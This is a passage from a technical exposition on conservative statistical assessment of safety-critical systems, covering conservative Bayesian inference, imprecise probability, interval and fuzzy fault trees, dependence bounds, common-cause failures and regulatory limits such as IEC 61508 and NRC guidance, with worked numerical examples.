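The same record supports the claim to very different degrees under the other methods, as the next table shows. For the imprecise Dirichlet model, the table gives the lowest probability that any prior in the set assigns to the claim.

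| Method | Confidence that p is at most 0.001 after 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|
| Classical | 0.632 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 1 | 0.632 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0.265 |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 0.9 | 0.957 |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 0.5 | 0.711 |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 0.1 | 0.215 |

Most of the 0.957 comes from the engineers' initial 0.9. The test multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.9048/0.3677, or about 2.5, whatever θ is. The method is conservative about everything the assessor has not stated, but it does not check θ itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the fraction of similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as their designers hoped. An assessor without such a record has little basis for choosing 0.9.

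A conservative method can thus need less testing than the classical one. With θ = 0.9, the pump needs about 830 clean demands for 95% confidence in 0.001, against 2,995 for the classical method. The two methods need the same number if θ is about 0.56. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the same theorem to automated cars and found the same pattern, with fewer than 1,000 clean miles needed for the same ε and b. However, no amount of clean testing will support a claim stricter than ε, because the stated belief allows p to be exactly ε and nothing in it makes a smaller value more likely.

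A single failure can greatly reduce the confidence. Suppose the pump fails once in 1,001 demands. The worst prior then places the good 90% at the lowest failure probability that the assessor considers possible, rather than at ε, because a failure is least likely there. If that floor is 0.000001, the confidence drops from 0.957 to 0.024, and the pump needs about 7,660 successful demands in total to bring it back to 0.95. If the assessor sets no floor, the good pumps could be perfect, so the failure rules them out. The confidence then falls to zero and stays there, however many later demands succeed.

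### The worst prior depends on the question

Zhao and colleagues show that an analyst cannot use the same worst prior for every question about a system. The worst prior for the claim "p is at most 0.001" is not the worst for the expected value of p. Using one in place of the other always errs towards optimism, because the true worst prior gives, by definition, the least favourable answer that the stated beliefs allow.

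The error can be large, as the pump example shows. Suppose the pump has had only 100 demands, all without failure, and θ and ε are the same as before. The prior that maximizes the expected failure probability places the doubtful 10% at about 0.0104, because a pump that bad would still have a fair chance of passing 100 demands and would add a lot to the average. For the claim about 0.001, the worst prior places the 10% just above 0.001.

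| Quantity | With its own worst prior | With the other question's worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that p is at most 0.001 | 0.908 | 0.962 |
| Expected value of p | 0.00049 | 0.00018 |

An assessor who swapped the priors would claim 95% confidence that the evidence does not support, and would underestimate the expected failure probability by a factor of 2.7. After 1,000 failure-free demands, however, the swap happens to change the confidence only from 0.957 to 0.962, so an analyst who tried it on that record alone might conclude that it was harmless.

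### Predicting a run of future demands

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for a third quantity, the probability that software will handle its next m demands without failure. The assessor may state beliefs about any number of ranges for p, and the record may include failures. Salako and Muhammad compare their results with a 1997 calculation by Bev Littlewood and David Wright, who used a uniform prior.

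To make the comparison fair, Salako and Muhammad keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of p: below 0.000001, from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and above 0.0001. They then allow every prior that gives those ranges the same probabilities. The claim is a 99.0% probability of no failure in the next 46 demands, and the table gives the total number of demands, including failures, needed to support it.

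| Failures so far | Uniform prior | Worst prior with the same three probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

With no failures, the worst prior needs about ten times as many demands as the uniform prior. The uniform prior spreads its probability evenly between 0.0001 and 1, so most of it falls on poor software that a few thousand failure-free demands rule out. The worst prior concentrates that probability at about 0.00024, where software can pass tens of thousands of demands and still risk failing in the next 46. Nonparametric predictive inference also has a cautious lower bound, but it needs only 4,603 failure-free demands, one more than the uniform prior.

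The figure of 46,861 is not a standard requirement for software, however. A uniform prior makes it 99.99% probable that p is above 0.0001, so these assessors begin almost certain that the software misses a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Few would test software they thought so poor, and assessors with better evidence would need fewer demands. The comparison shows how much of the uniform prior's result comes from its smooth shape, and nobody chose that shape on the basis of evidence.

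Salako and Muhammad also show that the number of demands required depends on the claim. They chose two more claims that the uniform prior supports after the same 4,602 clean demands, one about the next 500 demands and one about the next 1,000. Under the worst priors, these claims require 49,322 and 51,882 demands. If the middle range of the assessor's beliefs extended above about 0.00022 instead of ending at 0.0001, then after one failure no number of further clean demands could support the 46-demand claim.

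### Records that omit the type of failure

The counts may be less informative than they look. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in an automated car that decides whether to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by not intervening when it should (a miss). Some logs record which happened, but others record only that the monitor failed.

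The assessor in their example is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and wants 95% confidence in some bound b. As long as the log contains no failures, every version of the analysis requires the same number of failure-free decisions, so the missing detail has no effect.

The results differ after one failure. Suppose the monitor reaches 95% confidence after about 9 × 10¹¹ clean decisions and then fails once. Three analyses give the further clean decisions needed to restore the confidence:

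- If the log omits the type, the monitor needs about 10¹⁰.
- If the log gives the type, and the assessor believes that neither type can have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, it needs about 10¹³.
- If the log gives the type, but the assessor has set a minimum only for the two types together, no number is enough.

The more detailed log leads to the harsher result because a good monitor may fail almost entirely in one way. Suppose the one failure was a false alarm. A monitor that meets the target might have nearly all of its small failure probability in misses. A false alarm would then be almost impossible, so seeing one would be strong evidence that the monitor doesn't meet the target. An analyst who knows only that "a failure" occurred can't make this argument, so the worst-case calculation leaves it out. The result is guaranteed to be conservative only for the evidence and statistical model used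 in the calculation.

Salako and Muhammad propose a method for logs that do not record whether each failure was a false alarm or a miss. The assessor calculates the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two types and reports the lowest. This is conservative, but the lowest value is zero if the assessor has set only the joint minimum.

Their analysis allows for missing detail but not for wrong entries. They assume that each intervention has been correctly judged necessary or unnecessary, and they note that this is hard because braking changes what happens next. If some failures are logged as successes, the claim could be too optimistic, and none of these figures measures that error. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, by contrast, any chance of wrong entries, however small, keeps the bounds for the next outcome at 0 and 1 whatever the data.

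### When the demands are not independent

The calculations so far treat 1,000 failure-free demands as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, but tests often come in similar groups. A crew may start the pump every morning in the same mild weather, or a test rig may miss the same fault each time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown to conservative Bayesian inference, the probability that a failure immediately follows another failure. The assessor then states how likely it is that outcomes cluster.

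In one of their examples, the assessor is 75% sure that p is at most 0.00001 and wants to claim that it is at most 0.0001. If the assessor is certain that demands are independent, each demand without a failure raises confidence in the claim. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first and then falls. A very long run without failures becomes suspicious, because one would expect it from a poor system tested repeatedly under easy conditions.

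The fall does not occur if the system might be perfect, as a simple protection system might be. But the confidence levels off below 1. By Salako and Zhao's formula, this ceiling is almost exactly θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the prior probability that the system is perfect and φ is the prior probability that outcomes cluster. With θ = 0.7 and φ = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.875. More tests of the same kind can't raise it, so the assessor needs a different kind of evidence, such as tests under harsher conditions.

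Records from another site raise a similar problem. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, just enough to support their claim there. If the assessor is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, supporting the claim there takes a further 19 million miles without a fatality in that city. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it takes about 170 million, more than in the first city. The strong prior belief was about the first city, so it supports the claim in the second only to the extent that the assessor trusts the comparison between them.

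### Cattaneo's objection

Cattaneo (2013), in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, uses a small example to dispute the claim, often made by supporters of interval methods, that these methods are more robust than ordinary Bayesian ones. Robust here means less sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. In the example, six of seven trials have succeeded, and a person must bet on the eighth. Betting on success wins 1 if the trial succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, while betting on failure loses 1 or wins 4 in the same cases. Success is therefore the better bet if its probability is above 0.8.

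In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the better bet here depends on the prior. Jeffreys's prior gives a success probability of 6.5/8, or 0.8125, which makes betting on success better, while the uniform prior gives 7/9, or 0.778, which makes betting on failure better. The imprecise Dirichlet model was meant to avoid such arbitrary choices, but the person still has to choose s. Cattaneo compares the two usual values of s for someone who picks the bet with the better worst case.

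| | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next trial succeeds | 0.750 to 0.875 | 0.667 to 0.889 |
| Worst expected result of betting on success | −0.25 | −0.67 |
| Worst expected result of betting on failure | −0.38 | −0.44 |
| Choice | success | failure |

The decision reverses when s passes 4/3, which lies between Walley's two recommended values, so it depends on an arbitrary choice of s. Cattaneo concludes that interval methods are in general no more robust than Bayesian ones, because they move the arbitrary choice from the prior to the set of priors.

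Walley had already replied that the results for different values of s are nested. The range for s = 2 contains the range for s = 1, whereas switching from one single prior to another replaces one answer with another. So someone who accepts a bet only if it is better at every probability in the range can never get opposite answers from two values of s. Increasing s can change a decision only to "undecided". In the example, both ranges include 0.8, so the person is undecided either way.

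Cattaneo answers that the nesting helps only those who are allowed to remain undecided. Anyone who must choose needs a further rule, which can bring the reversal back. If abstaining is allowed, a Bayesian can abstain too, by assigning abstention a small value. With a value of 0.1, the Bayesian bets on failure under the uniform prior but abstains under Jeffreys's prior, so changing the prior no longer leads to opposite bets.

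Cattaneo is right that a decision can depend on s. If a regulator requires a failure probability of at most 0.001, then after the 1,000 clean demands the upper bound is 0.000999 with s = 1, so the pump passes, and 0.001996 with s = 2, so it fails. But nesting is more useful in a safety assessment than in a bet, because only errors in one direction are dangerous. A pump that passes with s = 2 also passes with every smaller s, so an assessor who is unsure about s knows which value is the cautious one. The same holds for θ in conservative Bayesian inference. Lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the confidence in the pump from 0.957 to 0.908, and an assessor who cannot decide between the two can report 0.908. Nesting does not tell the assessor where to stop, however, since a larger s or a smaller θ would always be more cautious.

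## Carrying the bounds through a system model

Once each component has bounds, the analyst needs bounds for the whole installation. The usual model is a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event at the top down through AND and OR gates to the failures of single components. An AND gate fails only if all its inputs fail, and an OR gate fails if any of them does. A program can calculate the probability of the top event from a single failure probability for each component. When the components have bounds instead, the analyst has to find the lowest and highest probabilities that this calculation can produce.

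### Two runs for a monotone tree

A tree built only from AND and OR gates is monotone, and two runs of the program are enough: one with every component at its lower bound and one with every component at its upper bound. Jacob, Dubois and Cardoso (2011), in *Uncertainty handling in quantitative BDD-based fault-tree analysis by interval computation*, show why by singling out one component. Suppose it fails with probability a, independently of the others. Let P₁ be the probability of the top event if this component has failed, and P₀ the probability if it works. Then

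P(top event) = P₀ + a(P₁ − P₀).

Neither P₀ nor P₁ depends on a, so the result is linear in a. In a monotone system P₁ is never below P₀, so the result never falls as a rises, whatever the other components' values. Raising the components to their upper bounds one after another therefore never lowers the result, and it reaches its maximum when all of them are there.

This rule assumes that all the components can be at their worst together. Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, study cases where they cannot. Suppose two parallel pumps share a fixed maintenance budget, so that their failure probabilities always add up to 0.0011, and each lies between 0.0001 and 0.001. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail is between 1 and 3 in ten million. The two runs give 0.1 to 10 in ten million, which is safe but much too wide. Ferson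 and Kreinovich also warn that interval analysts sometimes call two ranges "independent" when any value in one can occur with any value in the other, which does not imply that the pumps fail independently.

Some systems that are not monotone still need only two runs. The tank that overflows when its inlet valve sticks open while the pump is running has its highest overflow probability with the worst valve and the best pump. The analyst only has to know whether each component's failure raises or lowers the result. The analysis is harder when a component's failure can do either, depending on the state of the others. As with the two-channel monitor, the analyst must then try every combination of lower and upper bounds for these components. Ten of them need 1,024 runs, and thirty need more than a billion. If several components share one unknown value, even trying every combination may not be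 enough, because the extreme can lie between the bounds.

Jacob and colleagues find few such components in practice. They come mostly from models that include operating modes, which are not failures, and from failures that exclude each other. A formula that is not monotone everywhere can also be monotone over the range that matters. For example, the probability that exactly one of three components fails has slope 1 − 2b − 2c + 3bc against the first component's probability, where b and c are the probabilities of the other two. The slope can be negative, but it is positive whenever b and c are both below one third, so two runs are again enough when failures are rare.

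### Fuzzy fault trees

An expert may think that a valve's failure probability is most plausibly 0.0003, with 0.0001 and 0.001 as the extremes. A fuzzy number records this by giving each value a degree between 0 and 1. In the simplest form, the degree rises linearly from 0 at 0.0001 to 1 at 0.0003, then falls linearly to 0 at 0.001. The values with a degree of at least 0.5 then run from 0.0002 to 0.00065. Analysts call such a range a cut, and there is one for every degree.

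Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, prove that for a monotone tree the cuts of the result can be computed directly from the cuts of the inputs. For each chosen degree, the analyst runs any ordinary fault-tree program once with the lower ends of the input cuts and once with the upper ends, and the two results are the ends of the top event's cut. Dang and colleagues needed less than three seconds per tree on 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 nodes. They also give a faster method, which works upwards gate by gate, for trees in which no component feeds more than one gate.

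The result does not keep the triangular shape of the inputs, though earlier analysts often assumed it did. If two of these valves are in parallel and fail independently, the cut at 0.5 has an upper end of 0.00065², or 4.2 in ten million. A triangle with the correct peak and extremes would give 5.5 in ten million. Dang and colleagues say that such approximations generally overestimate the top event's probability and are not guaranteed to be accurate.

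An interval is a fuzzy number whose values all have membership degree 1, and the widest cut of a fuzzy result is the ordinary interval. Any further detail inside that interval comes from the shape chosen for the inputs. The degrees are not probabilities, so the cut at 0.5 does not have a 50% chance of containing the true value.

### Variables that appear more than once

Combining the ranges step by step to save effort lets a variable that appears twice take two values at once, as with the monitor. For two-out-of-three voting with a shared p, the formula is 3p² − 2p³. If p lies between 0.01 and 0.1, then 3p² lies between 0.0003 and 0.03, and 2p³ between 0.000002 and 0.002. Subtracting the largest value of the second term from the smallest value of the first gives a lower bound of −0.0017, which is not a possible probability, and subtracting the smallest from the largest gives an upper bound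 of about 0.03.

| Calculation | Range for the voting system |
|---|---|
| 3p² − 2p³, term by term | −0.0017 to 0.0300 |
| p²(3 − 2p), factor by factor | 0.00028 to 0.0298 |
| Term by term on nine equal slices of the range, then combined | 0.00028 to 0.0285 |
| Whole formula at p = 0.01 and p = 0.1 | 0.000298 to 0.0280 |

Rewriting the formula helps a little here. Slicing always works if the slices are fine enough, and Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) recommend it in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* as the easiest technique for formulas that cannot be rearranged. But for a monotone system, the method in the last row is exact and takes less computation.

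Fault-tree software can cause the same problem without showing the analyst a formula. Many programs store the tree as a binary decision diagram, a chart that branches on one component at a time. For an OR gate with inputs a and b, the diagram gives a + (1 − a)b, in which a appears twice. With a between 0.3 and 0.8 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, Jacob and colleagues get 0.38 to 1.22 by interval arithmetic, against a true range of 0.58 to 0.92. They also analysed the loss of rudder control on an aircraft, using a non-monotone model. Step-by-step interval arithmetic gave 0.0053 to 0.0357, and the exact method gave 0.0068 to 0.0275.

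Those errors are on the safe side because the interval, though too wide, contains the true value. Some corrections lose that property. Belkacem, Lounis and colleagues, in *An Imprecise Fault Tree Approach to Quantifying Reliability Bounds*, studied a boiler whose feedwater level may fall too low. Interval arithmetic gave a probability of 0.002 to 0.23. They then replaced each component's formula with a straight-line approximation around the middle of its range, which keeps track of repeated variables, and got 0.006 to 0.18. Some of the component bounds came out negative, and they set these to zero.

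The straight-line approximation ignores curvature, which can make the upper bound too low. Suppose a component fails at 0.0001 per hour and is repaired at a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 per hour. In the long run it is out of service for a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the time, where λ is the failure rate and μ is the repair rate. This fraction ranges from 0.0010 to 0.0099. The straight-line approximation at the middle of the repair-rate range gives 0.0003 to 0.0033, so its upper bound is a third of the true one. Some of the narrowing in the boiler study may therefore come from the approximation. Because the fraction always rises with the failure rate and falls with the repair rate, evaluating it at the two extremes for each component would have given exact ranges.

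A shared component causes a more dangerous error. Suppose two redundant channels each have their own sensor but share a power supply, and a channel fails if its sensor or the supply fails. Each sensor and the supply has a failure probability between 0.0001 and 0.001. An analyst working up the tree gate by gate finds that each channel fails with probability up to 0.002, then multiplies the two channel probabilities as if the channels were independent, which gives at most 0.000004. But a supply failure alone disables both channels, so the true range is 0.0001 to 0.001, and the calculated interval lies entirely below it. A program that evaluates the whole tree together, such as one based on decision diagrams, avoids the mistake if the tree shows the supply as one component.

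### Unknown dependence

The diagram showed the power supply, but often an analyst doesn't know whether two components tend to fail together and has only their separate probabilities of failure, a and b. These still limit the probability that both fail. The limits are named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet and take a few lines to derive.

"Both fail" is part of "A fails" and part of "B fails", so its probability cannot exceed the smaller of a and b. For the other end, the probability that at least one fails equals a + b minus the probability that both do. It cannot exceed 1, so the probability that both fail is at least a + b − 1, and of course at least 0. Hence

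max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b).

The same identity gives limits on the probability that either fails. The lower limit is the larger of a and b, and the upper limit is a + b, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. Fréchet proved in 1935 that no narrower limits hold for every possible dependence between the failures.

Now let both components have failure probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.001.

| What the analyst assumes | Both fail | Either fails |
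|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.0002 to 0.0020 |
| Joint failure at least as likely as under independence | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ | 0.0001 to 0.0020 |
| Nothing | 0 to 10⁻³ | 0.0001 to 0.0020 |

The assumption about dependence hardly affects the upper bound for a series system, where either failure is enough, but it changes the upper bound for a redundant pair by a factor of a thousand. If we know that shared manufacture and maintenance can only make joint failure more likely, as in the middle row, the lower bound rises but the upper bound stays the same. Adding a third or fourth parallel component doesn't help either, because the upper bound is still the failure probability of the most reliable component.

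Voting can do even worse. With three sensors, each failing with probability at most 0.001, the expected number of failed sensors is at most 0.003. Every wrong vote involves at least two failed sensors, so the probability of a wrong vote is at most 0.003/2 = 0.0015. The system reaches this figure, which is worse than the 0.001 of a single sensor, if the sensors only ever fail in pairs. Applying Fréchet's limits gate by gate would give an upper bound of 0.003, because each sensor appears in two of the three pairs and the repetition again widens the result. Ferson and colleagues describe using linear programming to find the exact limits in such cases.

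Their example shows where in a fault tree the independence assumption matters. A pump fills a pressure tank until a pressure switch cuts it off. If the switch fails, a timer should stop the pump after 60 seconds. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if the pump's relay sticks, or if the pressure switch fails together with any of three parts of the emergency shutdown. The component probabilities are exact and range from 0.000005 to 0.0001. Assuming independence, the rupture probability is 0.000035 per demand. With no assumption about dependence, it is between 0.00003 and 0.00014. Nearly all the increase comes from the AND gate that joins the pressure switch to the emergency shutdown, which contributes 0.000000016 under independence and up to 0.0001 when the dependence is unknown.

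Ferson and colleagues conclude that the default should be no assumption, since an unjustified assumption of independence can hide a risk. This default helps identify which gates a safety claim depends on, but the assessment should not stop there. A redundant pair reaches its upper bound of 0.001 only if neither pump ever fails without the other. Few engineers would believe this of two pumps of different makes in different rooms, and an assessor who always allowed for it could never credit redundancy. Claiming that a pair is safer than one pump requires evidence about how often the two fail together.

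### The common-cause share

Engineers usually express that evidence as a common-cause share, written β, the fraction of a channel's failures that strike both channels. A flood, a fire, a bad batch of oil or a mistake by one maintenance crew can all do so. Each channel then fails from a shared cause with probability βp and from causes of its own with probability (1 − β)p. If those separate causes are independent, the pair fails with a probability of about

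βp + (1 − β)²p².

With p between 0.0001 and 0.001 this gives the following ranges.

| β | Both channels fail | Upper bound divided by lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10 |

Common-cause failures contribute more to the pair's failure probability than independent failures once β, the common-cause share, exceeds roughly p, the failure probability of each channel. For channels that fail once in a thousand demands, a common-cause share of 0.1 per cent doubles the pair's failure probability. Ferson and colleagues cite Vesely and others, who warned in a 1981 handbook that common causes often dominate random hardware failures. A third channel adds almost no protection if the same causes would disable it too.

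β is uncertain as well, and the imprecise Dirichlet model can bound it from records. Suppose a channel has failed 30 times, and in two of those cases the other channel failed from the same cause. With s = 2, β lies between 2/32 and 4/32. The pair's failure probability increases with both β and p, so two calculations give its range, 0.000006 to 0.00013. The upper end is about 126 times the figure for independence and an eighth of the figure for unknown dependence. The assessor has used two joint failures to earn that factor of eight, and a reviewer can check the records behind it.

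### Averaging an unknown that both channels share

An analyst who prefers a single probability can average over p, but only after calculating the system's failure probability for each value of p. Suppose both channels come from one batch, which has a 90% chance of being good, with p = 0.0001, and a 10% chance of being bad, with p = 0.01. Given the quality of the batch, the channels fail independently, so both fail with probability p². The average of p is 0.00109, and its square is 1.2 in a million. But the average of p² is 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 10 in a million, more than eight times as high.

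The gap equals the variance of p, so it is zero only if p is known exactly. It arises because the bad batch accounts for almost all the joint failures, and averaging p before squaring it dilutes the bad batch with the good one. The same effect makes the two channels look dependent. If one fails, the probability that the batch is bad rises from 10% to 92%, and the probability that the other channel also fails rises from 0.0011 to 0.0092. Records of such pairs would include joint failures that were not caused by a flood or fire.

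The interval calculation avoids this mistake because it never replaces p with its average. Evaluating the pair at both bounds of p gives 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which contains the correct average. But the calculation ignores how rare bad batches are, so an analyst with good evidence for the 10% figure loses useful information by using only the interval.

### Probability boxes

Probability boxes extend the bounds from single probabilities to quantities that vary, such as lifetimes or response times. A box has two curves, which give the lowest and highest probability that the quantity is at most x, for each value x. For a pump with a constant failure rate λ between 0.000001 and 0.00001 per hour, the curves are 1 − exp(−λt) at the two rates, with t in hours. The probability of failure within a year is therefore between 0.0087 and 0.084.

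To calculate with a box, the analyst cuts it into horizontal slices, each of which has a share of the probability and covers an interval of values. Ferson and colleagues' 2003 report on constructing these boxes uses 100 slices of 0.01 each, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose a detector takes 1 to 2 seconds to respond in 90% of cases and 4 to 6 seconds in the other 10%. The valve it controls takes 3 to 5 seconds to close in 90% of cases and 6 to 8 seconds in the other 10%. If the two times are independent, the analyst pairs every slice of one with every slice of the other, adds the intervals and multiplies the probabilities.

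| Detector | Valve | Total time in seconds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | 4 to 7 | 0.81 |
| fast | slow | 7 to 10 | 0.09 |
| slow | fast | 7 to 11 | 0.09 |
| slow | slow | 10 to 14 | 0.01 |

If the valve must close within 9 seconds, it always misses the deadline in the last row, never in the first, and possibly in the middle two. The probability of missing it is therefore between 0.01 and 0.19. If the dependence between the quantities is unknown, the range is 0 to 0.2, because the slow cases might never coincide. With 100 slices for each quantity, the table has 10,000 rows, which the program merges back into 100 before the next step.

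The method relies on the two quantities being different. Ferson and colleagues warn that if the same quantity enters twice and the program treats the entries as independent, the result may not contain the truth. Suppose a safety routine uses the detector twice in a row, and a detector that is slow the first time is equally slow the second. The total then has a 10% chance of lying between 8 and 12 seconds. Pairing the slices as if they were independent makes that chance 1%, so the upper bound on the probability of exceeding 8 seconds is too low by a factor of ten.

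### Why the bounds widen, and limits on the failure rate

A component failure probability between 0.0001 and 0.001 has an upper bound ten times the lower. If two such components are in parallel and fail independently, the system's upper bound is 100 times its lower, and with four it is 10,000 times, because the ratios multiply along with the probabilities. In a series system of rare failures the ratio stays at about ten. Common causes bring the ratio for redundant systems back towards ten, as the table for β showed, because they raise the lower bound by a much larger factor than the upper. A very wide interval for a redundant system therefore often means that the model assumes independence.

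When the analyst knows little about the shape of a lifetime distribution, bounds can widen rapidly even for components in series. *Overcoming some limitations of imprecise reliability models* (Kozine and Krymsky, 2011) gives this rapid widening as a main reason why engineers rarely use such models. Suppose two independent components in series each have a mean lifetime of 10,000 hours, and the analyst knows only that no lifetime exceeds some maximum T. In the worst case, each component either fails at once or lasts until T. The probability that a component lasts until T must then be 10,000/T to give a mean of 10,000 hours. The system survives only if both components do, so its mean lifetime is 10,000²/T. That is 1,000 hours if T is 100,000 hours and 100 hours if T is a million. Nobody knows T, so the lower bound is as arbitrary as the analyst's choice of it. With constant failure rates, the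 system's mean lifetime would be 5,000 hours.

Kozine and Krymsky address this by putting limits on the failure rate itself at every age. Items then cannot all fail at the same instant, and T drops out of the calculation. They prove that, under a mild condition, the failure rate in the worst and best cases is always at one of its two limits, so the analyst only has to find the times when it jumps between them.

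They work through the case of a component whose chance of surviving to a certain age is known. For example, suppose 95% of items survive 1,000 hours. Without limits on the failure rate, the mean lifetime could be as low as 950 hours, if 5% failed at once and the rest just after 1,000 hours, and it has no upper limit. If the rate always lies between 0.00001 and 0.0001 per hour, the mean lifetime is between about 10,500 and 96,000 hours. The lowest mean comes from a rate that is high for the first 459 hours, low until 1,000 hours and high afterwards. The highest comes from the opposite pattern. *Computing interval-valued reliability measures* (Kozine and Krymsky, 2017) extends the approach with optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time.

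The improvement depends on the limits being right. The failure rate of a battery that wears out sharply after five years, or of seals that fail across a whole batch in the first frost, can briefly exceed the upper limit, and the failures occur during that period. Even with limits on the rate, the ratios of upper to lower limit still multiply in a redundant system. Over 100 hours, a component with the rate limits above fails with probability between 0.001 and 0.01, and an independent pair between one in a million and one in ten thousand.

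## Comparing the bounds with a required limit

A safety requirement usually sets a limit, such as "the pump may fail on at most one demand in 1,000". An assessor with a single figure checks whether it is above the limit. With bounds, there are three possible outcomes. If the upper bound is at or below the limit, the system meets the requirement. If the lower bound is above the limit, the system does not meet it. If the limit lies between the bounds, the evidence is not enough to determine whether the system meets the requirement.

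Two redundant channels, each with a failure probability between 0.0001 and 0.001, can produce all three outcomes. Suppose the required limit is that both fail together on at most 5 demands in a million.

| What the analyst assumes about joint failures | Both fail, per million demands | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.01 to 1 | Meets the limit |
| Common-cause share between 2/32 and 4/32, from the records | 6 to 126 | Does not meet it |
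| Nothing | 0 to 1,000 | Open |

The channels are the same in every row, so the verdict depends entirely on what the analyst can justify about dependence.

### When one bound is enough

If the upper bound is below the limit, every value in the range is acceptable, and so is every average of those values. Two analysts who disagree about which values are more likely will both accept the system, and they don't need to agree on whether the range is a sensitivity range or a set of distributions. The lower bound does not affect the decision. Coolen and Utkin likewise recommend that decisions focus on the upper probability of an accident.

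In *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells operators that a simple bounding analysis may be enough if a risk figure is very small compared with its guideline.

Very little information can also be enough to reject a system. Coolen and Utkin consider two components in series. The first fails within 10 hours with probability 0.01, and the second has a mean lifetime between 50 and 60 hours. Suppose the system must survive 100 hours with probability at least 0.9. The second component survives that long with probability at most 0.6, because a higher probability would make its mean lifetime exceed 60 hours. The system therefore fails the requirement. Coolen and Utkin put the upper probability of survival at 0.59 if the components are independent and 0.99 if nothing is known about their dependence. The 0.99 should be 0.60, because the second component's limit applies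 whatever the dependence.

A lower bound above the limit suggests that the designers should change the system instead of testing it further. If the tests produced no failures, the lower bound is zero and so can't be above the limit.

### What the upper bound takes for granted

An upper bound below the required limit shows that the limit is met only if the model and the assumptions about dependence and operating conditions are right. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a client who wants to use an operating system in a safety function and has logs of about 100 million hours without failure. The client needs 30 million failure-free hours to claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence, but the claim holds only if the future inputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones.

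Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, not just similar. For example, a particular combination of inputs puts some software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its safety job. The old logs contain no such combination. If the new plant produces it once in 10,000 hours, the software fails at least that often, a thousand times more often than the client claims. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

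The claim also requires that someone notices every failure. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that confidence in a claim depends partly on whether its assumptions are true. Suppose an assessor would be 95% confident in a claim if the test conditions matched the real ones, and is 90% sure that they do. If the test provides no evidence about the system under other conditions, the assessor can justify only 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, confidence in the claim. More testing of the same kind cannot raise this above 90%.

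### Mean or upper confidence limit

Regulators differ over which figure an assessor should compare with the limit. For a pump that has started on all 1,000 test demands, the assessor could choose from at least four.

| Figure | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Mean, with Jeffreys's prior | 0.0005 |
| Mean, with a uniform prior | 0.0010 |
| 70% upper confidence limit | 0.0012 |
| 95% upper confidence limit | 0.0030 |

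With a required limit of 0.002, the pump passes on the first three figures and fails on the last.

The international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 cover automatic safety systems, such as the sensors and valves that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. They sort safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that acts on demand, SIL 1 requires an average failure probability below 0.1, SIL 2 below 0.01 and SIL 3 below 0.001.

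Boiteau, Doux and colleagues (2016) explain in *Uncertainties in Reliability Calculations According to IEC 61508 & 61511 Standards* that designers must allow for uncertainty in their reliability data in one of two ways. They can replace each component's average failure rate with its 70% upper confidence limit, or they can give each rate a probability distribution, simulate the system many times and report a cautious result, such as the value that the true figure has a 90% chance of being better than. IEC 61508 also offers designers Route 2H, under which they must improve the system until they are more than 90% confident that it meets its target. exida's *Back to the Basics 19 Route 2H* quotes the standard's further condition that the data come from equipment in a similar application and environment. In practice, according to Boiteau and colleagues, analysts seldom allow for uncertainty as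 the standards require.

According to the consultancy Kenexis, nobody can know an accident frequency exactly, but an analyst can name an upper bound and be confident that the frequency is below it.

The NRC uses the mean in its Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes that nuclear operators want to make to their plants' licensing terms. The main measure is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. The NRC does not normally consider a change that raises this frequency by more than 1 in 100,000. For an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator must show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000. The NRC will consider a smaller increase without a calculation of the total.

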